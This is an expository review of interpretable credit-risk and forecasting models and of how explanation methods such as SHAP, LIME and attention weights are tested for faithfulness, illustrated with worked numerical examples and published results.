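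Chen and colleagues built their HELOC model from yes-or-no conditions. One feature, for example, is a risk score from an outside source, on which higher is safer. The model adds a value for each threshold the score falls below: 0.782 for 64, 0.748 for 71, 0.595 for 76 and 0.768 for 81. Everyone with a recorded score also gets −1.094. An applicant who scores 33 is below all four thresholds, so her total for this feature is 1.799. Someone who scores 78 is below only the last threshold and gets −0.326. The full model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, computes a default probability from each group and combines the ten in a weighted sum.

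### Monotonic constraints

Chen and colleagues required all four amounts to be zero or positive, so a lower outside score never reduces the estimated risk. Without such a monotonic constraint, a model might rate five missed payments as safer than four because the few borrowers with five in the training data happened to repay.

Boosted trees can also have monotonic constraints. If predicted risk must never fall as missed payments increase, the software rejects any split that would give the branch with more missed payments a lower output. It also limits the values further down each branch so later splits cannot reverse the order. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports that XGBoost and LightGBM work roughly this way, while CatBoost, another boosting library, adjusts the trees' outputs after each round.

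Koklev fitted boosted models with and without constraints on five public credit data sets and compared their AUC. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On data from the online lender Lending Club, with 829,347 training loans, constraining three of eight features lowered AUC by about 0.1%. On data from 7,352 Polish companies, constraining 41 of 64 features lowered AUC by 2.4% on average and raised the squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%. Constraints seem to barely worsen predictions for a large lender that applies them to a few obvious features.

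Monotonic constraints guarantee only the direction of a feature's effect, with every other feature held fixed. A constrained model with 500 trees is still a black box, because nobody can read off how much a missed payment adds to the predicted risk.

### Do readable models predict worse?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, so the lender could use it instead. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. This argument is strong against methods such as LIME, which imitate the black box with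 a second model, but weaker against counterfactuals, which claim only that a particular change to the inputs would change the decision. Anyone who can run the model can check, for example, whether it would have approved an applicant with 15% less debt.

Rudin also gives practical reasons to use models that can be read directly. If a risk form has 130 entries and clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half the forms contain an error, and a complicated model makes these errors harder to notice. In her work on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", at least for structured data with meaningful features. Most credit data is of this kind.

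The argument for complex models is that they predict better. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on credit data, in which models that combine many smaller ones consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC over logistic regression. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a similar gap in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports almost none among customers of Nykredit, a Danish lender that employs Brunholm.

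| Borrowers | Logistic regression | Complex model | Other readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, all models using bands (Chen and colleagues) | 0.801 | 0.800 (XGBoost) | 0.806 (additive) |
| Nykredit, test set (Brunholm and colleagues) | 0.890 | 0.894 (XGBoost) | 0.900 (daily data) |
| Nykredit, 2021 to 2024 (Brunholm and colleagues) | 0.882 | 0.885 (XGBoost) | 0.890 (daily data) |
| Taiwanese card holders (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | 0.775 (XGBoost) | – |
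| Southern European lender (Alcarva) | 0.734 | 0.792 (neural network) | – |

The gaps in the last two rows are too large for a lender to ignore. In Alcarva's data, out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, the neural network would rank about six more correctly than logistic regression. But logistic regression is the simplest readable model, so these gaps may overstate what a good additive model would lose. In the HELOC results, banding the features raised logistic regression's score from 0.771 to 0.801, while switching to XGBoost on the original features added 0.011. A lack of banding is unlikely to explain the Taiwanese gap, though, because Kanziga and colleagues describe a logistic regression that already uses weight of evidence.

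At Nykredit, the ordinary logistic regression used only three features, while XGBoost used 50. The best model was a logistic regression on daily account data, with a coefficient that varies over time. It beat ordinary logistic regression by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over XGBoost was not significant. When Brunholm and colleagues gave it only month-end data, it scored 0.892, so about four-fifths of its gain over ordinary logistic regression came from the daily data. This supports Rudin's view that better features can improve predictions more than a more complex algorithm can.

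General benchmarks suggest that readable models are almost as accurate as the best models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its additive model with interactions ranked in the top third on a large suite of tabular data sets, against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy mainly where interactions among many features dominate. A lender can find out whether its own data are like that only by fitting both kinds of model, and many would choose the more accurate one. The 20 finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, however transparent a system was.

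### Where readability runs out

An additive model that includes pairs of features can have too many parts to read, since 23 features form 253 possible pairs and 50 form 1,225. Even a single pair can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only a simple bell-shaped surface for each pair. On six data sets it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

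Some models are readable for only some borrowers. Kanziga and colleagues add a boosted correction to a scorecard and compute the scorecard's share of the output for each person. In the Taiwanese data, this hybrid matched XGBoost, but the scorecard's share reached 90% for only 6.3% of borrowers in the test set. They also used the method to predict who has a bank account, with survey data from four East African countries. Rural respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than urban ones to have a scorecard share below 70%, so they would more often get the predictions that are hardest to explain.

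The features themselves can be unreadable. The outside risk score in HELOC is the output of another model, so a reader can see how a score of 33 becomes 1.799 but not why the applicant scored 33. In the Nykredit model, coefficients can mislead when read one at a time. The coefficient for available funds is positive three months before the forecast and negative at the end, which seems to mean that having had more money three months ago makes a borrower riskier. Brunholm and colleagues explain that the coefficient curve captures the trend in funds. Of two borrowers with the same funds today, the model gives the higher risk to the one whose funds have fallen.

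Coefficients can also mislead when features overlap. Suppose a data set records the same missed payment in two columns, and a missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default. Coefficients of 0.9 and 0, 0.45 and 0.45, or 1.5 and −0.6 all give every borrower the same score, but the last pair makes a missed payment in the second column appear to lower the risk of default. A monotonic constraint would rule out the last pair, but it wouldn't determine which of the other two the model uses. Analysts try to avoid this problem by selecting features, as Brunholm and colleagues did. Their example of near-duplicates is gearing (credit limits divided by available funds) averaged over six months and over nine.

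A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong about borrowers. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules from data, warns that the rules may reflect bias or how the sample was collected, and that users should not treat the thresholds as causal without expert checks.

### Attention weights in forecasting networks

Some neural networks for forecasting produce numbers that look like a built-in explanation. They use attention, a step that takes a weighted average over past periods. The network turns the current situation into a list of numbers called a query, and each past period into two lists, a key and a value. It scores each period by multiplying the query and the key element by element, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the list's length. It then converts the scores s into weights that add up to 1:

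weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The output is the sum of each weight times its value. Here is an example with three months and, for simplicity, a single number as each value:

| Month | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | +0.07 |
| One earlier | 1 | 0.24 | 3.0 | +0.73 |
| Two earlier | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |

A chart of the weights would highlight the latest month, but the month before contributed about ten times as much to the output. In a real network, the values also mix information from several periods, and later layers change the result again.

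The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which researchers from Oxford and Google published in 2019, makes attention weights easier to interpret. Transformers usually run several attention calculations side by side, each with its own values, so an average of their weights has no clear meaning. The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses the same values in all of them, so the average weight is the one each value receives. It also computes a weight for each feature. However, a high attention weight can still fall on a small value.

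Many researchers nonetheless present attention as an explanation. García-García and colleagues class transformers that use attention as intrinsically interpretable, and *TSRM* (2025), which describes a forecasting model, highlights the model's largest attention weights as insight into its decisions. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) summarises the opposing evidence, most of it from language tasks. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can give similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still provide plausible explanations, depending on what counts as an explanation.

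A recent study by Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested a network that forecasts electricity demand for the next 24 hours, using attention over the weather and calendar data for those hours. Over 31 days, the forecast peaked at the same hour as actual demand 51.6% of the time. The hour with the most attention never matched the actual peak and missed it by a median of five hours. The weights followed a similar pattern from day to day and became nearly uniform when the researchers replaced the weather data with averages, so they did respond to the weather, but they didn't show when demand would peak. The test covers one month of electricity demand and one way of reading the weights, so it doesn't settle whether attention identifies the inputs that matter.

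*CVTA* (2026), which introduces a model for irregularly spaced data, tested that more directly. Setting the weights of the three most-attended variables to zero and rescaling the others made the forecasts substantially and consistently worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. The result shows that highly weighted variables matter to accuracy on average, but not that a variable with twice the weight matters twice as much. Removing the largest weights also changes the weighted average the most, so the forecasts would probably have worsened somewhat even if the weights were not faithful.

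Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, found that the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters had poor faithfulness. They were promoting a rival model, which forecasts from a learned periodic pattern and only 14% to 20% of past observations, and matches the error of leading black-box models.

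## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A reader can check a scorecard's result by adding up its points. Nobody knows the true explanation of a black box's output, so researchers test whether the model behaves as a proposed explanation implies. They change the features that the explanation marks as important, run the model again and see whether the output changes as expected. Several measures score explanations this way, and they can rank the same two explanations differently.

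### Three measures and one small model

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the contributions as a forecast of how far the output will move:

Infidelity = average of [ (φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + …) − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here s(x) is the model's score for applicant x, I is a list of amounts to subtract from her features, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the contributions. The first bracket is the fall in the score that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual fall. The average runs over many choices of I and is 0 for a perfect explanation.

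DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 that need only a set R of features, the ones an explanation names as the main reasons:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the named features alone are enough to keep the model's output high, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the output drops without them. DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where an analyst can delete words. In a credit file, the analyst instead resets features to the values of a reference applicant.

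Suppose a model estimates a 50% default risk for an applicant with three risk factors: high card use, a missed payment and several recent credit applications. The reference applicant has none of them.

| Marks left on the file | Default risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Card use | 10% |
| Missed payment | 30% |
| Applications | 8% |
| Card use and missed payment | 36% |
| Card use and applications | 40% |
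| Missed payment and applications | 32% |
| All three | 50% |

SHAP divides the 45-point difference between her and the reference among the features. A simpler explanation resets one mark at a time and measures how far the risk falls. LIME with a narrow kernel gives roughly the same result. In the table below, infidelity uses the same three single resets, and R is the feature with the largest contribution.

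| | SHAP | One reset at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Card use | 14 | 18 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 10 |
| Applications | 11 | 14 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 41.7 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 20 | 40 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 10 | 18 |

SHAP does better on sufficiency and worse on the other two measures. The missed payment alone raises the risk to 30%, far more than any other single mark does. But without it the risk is still 40%, because card use and applications together raise the risk nearly as much as all three marks do.

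The infidelity ranking of two explanations can also reverse depending on which resets are averaged. Averaged over all seven ways of resetting one, two or three marks, SHAP scores 42.1 and the simpler explanation 86.4, so SHAP does better because lower infidelity is better. An infidelity score is therefore incomplete without a list of the resets used.

### Why the measures disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of the three measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. It constructs a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of one output, each the best on a different measure. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of 0 comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's score never falls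 when a feature switches on, so the reversals don't depend on unusual behaviour in the model. The proof uses only one example, so it doesn't show how often the measures would disagree about a real credit model.

They then describe any such measure in three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is the rule for deciding whether the model's response to one comparison supports the explanation. The aggregation combines the assessments into one score. For infidelity, the comparisons are the random changes I, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual fall, and the aggregation is the average. Switching from three resets to seven in the example above changed only the comparisons.

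Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. One, faithfulness correlation, resets random groups of features and correlates the actual falls in the model's output with the summed contributions of the features in each group. Because a correlation ignores scale, doubling every contribution would leave this score unchanged, though it could make the infidelity score much worse. This insensitivity to scale would matter to someone who reads the contributions as percentage points of risk, though it may not matter to someone who wants only a ranking of reasons.

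Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they compute different quantities, so better calculation would not resolve the disagreement. In their view, a faithful explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour, but this definition does not settle what the explanation asserts. A reader can take a table of contributions as a prediction of what each reset would do, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top few reasons. The tester therefore has to justify a measure from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

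For the 50% applicant, a validator who wants to know what happens when the lender stops collecting card data should test the effect of removing that data. A manager who asks whether the missed payment would have been enough for a refusal should test the model with that payment as the only mark against the applicant. The question doesn't always point to a single measure. In the paper's case study of loan refusals, the setting settled some choices and left others open. This gives a firm some room to pick a measure that its explanations happen to pass. Firms can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so auditors have good reason to run their own tests.

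### The case against using the measures at all

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) draw a harsher conclusion in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They tested four fidelity measures on explanations they knew to be correct. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. For each of 2,000 further images, they followed the tree's path to its output and listed the pixels the tree had tested, with a weight for each. They then repeated the experiment with textured backgrounds instead of black ones.

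| Measure | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

None of the measures recognised the perfect explanation, and they concluded that such measures are not reliable enough for real use.

The pixels were certainly right, but their weights are questionable. The weights came from how much each test in the tree reduced impurity, a measure similar to entropy. Infidelity instead tests whether a weight equals the change in output when the pixel changes, so a poor score was likely. Region perturbation averages the fall in output as the tester replaces the top-ranked regions, and the true explanation need not score 1 on this measure. In the example of the 50% applicant, no single feature could score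 more than 18 points on comprehensiveness, however good the explanation. Some of the low scores in the first experiment may therefore reflect a mismatch between the explanation and the measure, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect.

The collapse between the two experiments is harder to dismiss because both used the same explanation method. Blacking out a pixel in the first set of images makes it look like background, which the tree has seen many times, but in the second set it puts a black dot on a texture, which the tree has rarely or never seen.

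### Inputs the model never saw

Testing an explanation by changing one input can create a credit file that could not exist. Suppose a lender records the card balance, the card limit and the share of the limit in use, and an applicant owes £4,500 on a limit of £5,000. Resetting the share from 90% to 30% without changing the other two gives a file in which £4,500 is 30% of £5,000. A boosted tree model still returns a number, because every input reaches a leaf in every tree, but no past borrower had such a file. If the output hardly changes, an explanation that named card use gets a bad score, when the cause may be the impossible file. Similarly, replacing yesterday's closing price in a price model with its ten-year average, without changing yesterday's return, makes the inputs inconsistent.

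Researchers have several partial remedies. Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked features and retrain the model, so that it isn't tested on gaps it never saw in training. This measures how much worse a new model does without those features, which may differ from how much the original relied on them. A developer can instead include files with missing parts in the training data from the start, but a bank that bought its model from a supplier can't. A tester can also change a feature so slightly that the file stays realistic, but this doesn't show what the model would do without the feature.

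Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score explanations on real cases only. They take the SHAP values for many past cases and average them within 20 bands of each feature to get a curve for each feature. They then add up the curves to predict the model's output for cases they held back. Explanations score higher when these predictions are closer to the model's output. Only the overall level of the sum is fitted to the model, so the fitting can't make a poor explanation look good.

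The researchers compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly, on 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets. One of the two methods, partial dependence, sets a feature to each possible value for everybody and averages the model's outputs at each value. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when the features were independent, and did best on real data with dependent features. But adding up one curve per feature leaves out interactions, so explanations of a model like the one for the 50% applicant would score low even if every local explanation were exact. The test also scores a whole set of explanations together, so it is of little help to someone checking a single letter.

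### Tests with a known answer

A tester who builds the data or the model can know the correct explanation in advance. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that the correct explanation of the data can differ from the correct explanation of the model. For example, simulated borrowers' defaults might depend only on income, while a model learns to use postcode because poorer borrowers live in certain areas. A test of faithfulness should mark an explanation that names postcode as correct, because the model uses it, even though postcode does not affect default in the simulation. Comparing explanations with the formula that generated the data is therefore safe only if the model has learned that formula.

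The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use a formula as the model instead of training one. With a linear formula, for example, anyone can work out the correct SHAP values by hand, so any other result comes from an error in the method or its settings.

A tester can also add a feature with a known effect to a real model. Suppose a lender's model ignores which branch took the application, and the tester adds 1.0 to the log-odds for everyone who applied at one branch. If 10% of the reference applicants came from that branch, SHAP should give branch a contribution of exactly +0.9 for its applicants and −0.1 for everyone else. Adding a column of random numbers to the training data is a weaker test, because a flexible model may learn to use the noise by chance, and a nonzero contribution would then be faithful.

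Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on about four million simulated cases with three features, each taking one of 101 values from 0 to 1. The label was "yes" when a sum of sine curves, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exceeded 0.6. To find the correct explanation, they lowered one feature by a single step and measured how much the network's output changed. The altered case could always have appeared in the network's training data. They ran similar tests on images and on time series made by tracing the outlines of cartoon birds, and found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tried.

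Their right answer also reflects a choice, because it is the effect of one small change to one feature. SHAP instead divides the whole difference from a reference among the features, so a correct SHAP value could score poorly on this test. Outlines of birds are very different from share prices, where the useful signal is faint and the patterns change.

Sometimes it is enough to know which of two explanations is worse. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures detected the damage. The infidelity measure missed it when explanations were shuffled. Complexity and sparseness, which reward short or concentrated explanations rather than faithful ones, gave the damaged versions better scores. A bank that chose its explanation method partly for brevity could therefore end up with the worse one.

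### A comparison on numerical forecasts

Most of these tests concern models that sort cases into classes. Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, compared explanations of numerical forecasts. The models predicted the yearly electricity use per square metre of 1,262 Irish households from 14 variables, such as floor area and the number of adults. The study used SHAP and LIME to explain an XGBoost model, and took the other explanations directly from an explainable boosting machine and a linear regression.

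| | SHAP | LIME | Explainable boosting | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation the model explains | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Consistency | 100% | 86% | 93% | 14% |
| Stability | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Change after resetting the top upward feature | −7.3 | −6.9 | −7.9 | −5.3 |
| Change after resetting the top downward feature | +6.4 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +6.2 |
| Overall score | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

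Consistency is the share of features whose contributions varied to a similar degree across five matched subsamples. Stability is the degree to which similar households share the same most important feature, not whether explanations survive retraining. To test faithfulness, Haag and colleagues replaced the feature with the largest upward contribution with its average and recorded the change in the forecast, then did the same for the feature with the largest downward contribution. All the forecasts moved in the expected direction, and they judged all four methods faithful in this case.

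The faithfulness rows can't rank the four methods, though, because they largely measure how strongly each model depends on its top feature. The linear regression's explanation is its own calculation, so it is perfectly faithful, yet it has the smallest change in the first of the two rows. SHAP and LIME can be compared fairly because they explain the same model. SHAP is ahead by 0.4 and 0.9, but these gaps are small given that the changes vary between households with a standard deviation of 5 to 7.

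The overall score exaggerates small differences between explanation methods. It rescales each measure so that the worst method scores close to zero, then multiplies the results and takes a root. LIME had the lowest stability, 0.63 against 0.72 for the best method, but its overall score fell as if it had failed on stability. A lender using this approach would do better to compare the scores on each measure.

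Haag and colleagues also count a model's accuracy towards the quality of its explanations, citing earlier evidence that better models allow better explanations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used 32 data sets to test LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes features. They found that more accurate models did not always have better explanations, and that explanation quality depended mainly on how complex the data were and how the features were distributed. It seems better to leave accuracy out of tests of faithfulness, since a useless price model can have a perfectly faithful explanation.

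### What a contribution cannot reveal

SHAP values cannot reliably answer some questions, even when they are computed exactly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency condition. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate one-feature curves, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from the reference to the input.

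Two models with one feature, card use, show the problem. The reference is 20% and the applicant is at 60%.

| Card use | Model A, log-odds | Model B, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 55% | −1.125 | −0.75 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Card use gets a SHAP value of +1.0 in both models. If the applicant cuts her card use to 55%, her estimated risk falls under model A and rises under model B. SHAP uses only the models' outputs at the two ends, so it can't distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any local behaviour and any contribution, a model exists that has both.

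It follows that no rule for guessing the model's local behaviour from the contribution is guaranteed to beat chance. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model that behaves like B, it is right no more than 20% of the time for some models that behave like A. A coin weighted 80 to 20 would do as well without using the contribution. A contribution near zero also doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew that conclusion about the criteria for admitting patients.

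The theorem requires that the reference include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the model come from a family flexible enough to include the awkward examples. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Boosted trees produce steps instead of the straight segments in the proof, but a tree model with many small steps could follow both curves in the table closely, so lenders who use boosted trees have no obvious way to avoid the problem.

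A bigger objection is that the guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, while lenders use trained models, which may behave more simply. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a very simple family of curves. At the point they study, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten small neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them on credit approvals. They used the contributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the tabular data sets, and no better than chance on others.

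The theorem does not make SHAP values false, because +1.0 is the correct gap between the applicant and the reference under both models. It also does not apply to linear models, where the contribution gives the right answer, or to the model's slope when the change is small enough.

Running the model again is still a reliable method. To test whether a model responds to a feature, a tester can try random values near the applicant's own. If the output changes noticeably over at least a tenth of that range, 22 tries have a 90% chance of detecting the change (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). For ten features changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which about 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. That takes little computing time for most credit models, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change at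 once.

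## How correlated inputs and retraining change an explanation

Many inputs to a financial model contain overlapping information. A share usually opens near its last closing price, its six-month return includes its three-month return, and a borrower's card balance and limit together determine utilisation. When two features overlap in this way, a model can use either one and predict equally well. Chance during training may determine which one it uses, and a faithful explanation will then reflect that chance result.

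### Three models with the same forecast

Suppose a lender buys card-use figures from two credit bureaus, A and B. The two figures are almost identical for every past borrower and average 40%. An applicant has 90% at both. The table shows three models the lender might have fitted and the applicant's SHAP values under two methods.

| Model | Log-odds of default | Interventional, A | Interventional, B | Observational, A | Observational, B |
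|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | −3 + 0.02A | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B-only | −3 + 0.02B | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mixed | −3 − 0.08A + 0.10B | −4.0 | +5.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

All three models estimate her risk of default at 23%, compared with 10% for a borrower with average card use. But the interventional method attributes the whole difference to bureau A in the A-only model and to bureau B in the B-only model.

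The two methods fill in absent features differently. The interventional method draws them from the reference group without regard to the known features. If the only known feature is the applicant's 90% at bureau A, the method fills in B with figures that average 40%. For the A-only model, A therefore gets 0.02 × 50 = 1.0, as in the earlier linear example, and B gets zero.

The observational (or conditional) method fills in B from borrowers who resemble the applicant on A. Those borrowers also have about 90% at B, so whichever figure is added first raises the output by 1.0 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. If the correlation between the bureaus' figures were only 0.5, with the same spread, the A-only model's values would be about 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

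The interventional method credits only features that the model uses, but it runs the model on unrealistic files. The −4 and +5 for the mixed model come from files with 90% at one bureau and 40% at the other, a combination no past borrower had. The observational method avoids such files, but it gives B half the credit for the A-only model's output, even though that model doesn't use B.

Unrealistic files can turn up once the model is in use. If bureau B is late with an update and still reports 40%, the applicant's estimated risk stays at 23% under the A-only model, drops to 10% under the B-only model and falls to 0.2% under the mixed model. The huge interventional values were a warning of this that the observational values did not give.

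### Which question each method suits

Researchers disagree about which method to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional method for almost all uses because they think the observational method confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the observational method for risk management, since running a model on unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large attributions.

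Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. They fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans and reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster in the interventional order. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that resetting it produces. Resetting features is still the right test for an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model would respond to.

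In the other test, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it gave some of the credit to informative genes that the fitted model had left out. An analyst who wants to know which borrower records carry information about default has a similar question, for which the particular model matters less.

Assigning importance to an unused feature can also reveal a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans by neighbourhood. If a model uses postcode but not race, observational Shapley values could still assign importance to race.

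The observational method is harder to compute because it requires estimating how all the features vary together. The version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts is only a rough substitute. It would give B a value of zero in a tree version of the A-only model, because no tree tests B. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) warn in *groupShapley* that this version's values can be highly inaccurate.

Overlap between inputs also affects explanations in real credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models to predict default on 32,581 loan applications. A record of earlier default was a leading predictor in their logistic regression, but SHAP ranked it 16th of 17 features in the combined model, which relied heavily on the loan grade. The loan grade already reflects earlier defaults. The ranking may describe the model accurately, but a reader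 could wrongly conclude that a past default hardly affects the decision.

### Grouping related features

The lender can avoid choosing between A and B by treating them as one feature, card use. Its value is then +1.0 in all three models under both methods. Jullum and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to groups, switching all the features in a group together, so the software never combines 90% at one bureau with 40% at the other. With 50 features in five groups, the formula uses 32 sets of groups instead of 1.1 quadrillion sets of features. Adding up the individual SHAP values in each group gives the same totals if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of one term per group, but not in general.

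Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at Discover, a US card lender, tested grouping in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). They simulated data with two nearly duplicate features and a third, independent one, then fitted two kinds of boosted model. One model almost ignored the first duplicate, and the other relied heavily on it. The models' predictions typically differed by 0.09, but their interventional values for the duplicates differed by 0.18 and 0.19. When the duplicates were grouped, the group's values differed by 0.05. They also proved that, on average over the data, observational values never differ by more than the predictions do, while interventional values have no such limit.

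Someone has to choose the groups. Sudjianto and Burakov put balance, limit and utilisation together, which avoids the impossible credit files described earlier. For forecasts, García-García and colleagues describe Vector SHAP, which groups all the past values of a variable, such as twelve months of interest rates. Jullum and colleagues see no standard way to form groups and suggest trying several groupings.

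A group total hides the individual contributions inside the group. The +1.0 for card use doesn't show which bureau the lender relied on, or that the mixed model would fail if one bureau sent an old figure. Contributions can also cancel out. If a recent missed payment adds 0.6 and ten clean years subtract 0.6, a group called payment history gets zero, although both facts mattered. Keeping the separate values on file for model validators therefore makes sense.

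### One hundred models from the same data

The three models in the bureau example were chosen to differ. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) measured how much rankings differ when only the random seed changes. The seed determines the software's random choices, such as which records each tree sees. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different seeds on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, covering April to September 2005. Of these accounts, 22% defaulted the next month. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781.

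For each model, they added up the absolute SHAP values of each of the 79 features and ranked the features by the total. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n the number of features. S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank over all the models and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models.

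The top and bottom of the ranking were stable across the 100 models. The credit limit came first in 96 and second in the other four. Being eight months behind in April came last in all of them, but only two accounts were that far behind, so the models had almost nothing to learn from it.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. One feature, whether the account used revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. About half of all accounts used revolving credit in any given month, and many of them were probably the same accounts each time, so a model could easily use one month in place of another. A single figure for overall agreement can look excellent even when a feature moves 46 places. The study covers one data set and one type of model. It ranks features over all borrowers, so it doesn't show how often one borrower's main reason would change.

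Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. If equally good models order the features differently, no method can produce rankings that are faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that every pair of features has an order. In the bureau example, a faithful ranking puts A first for the A-only model and B first for the B-only model, so it changes when retraining replaces one model with the other. Leaving A and B tied would avoid the change, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

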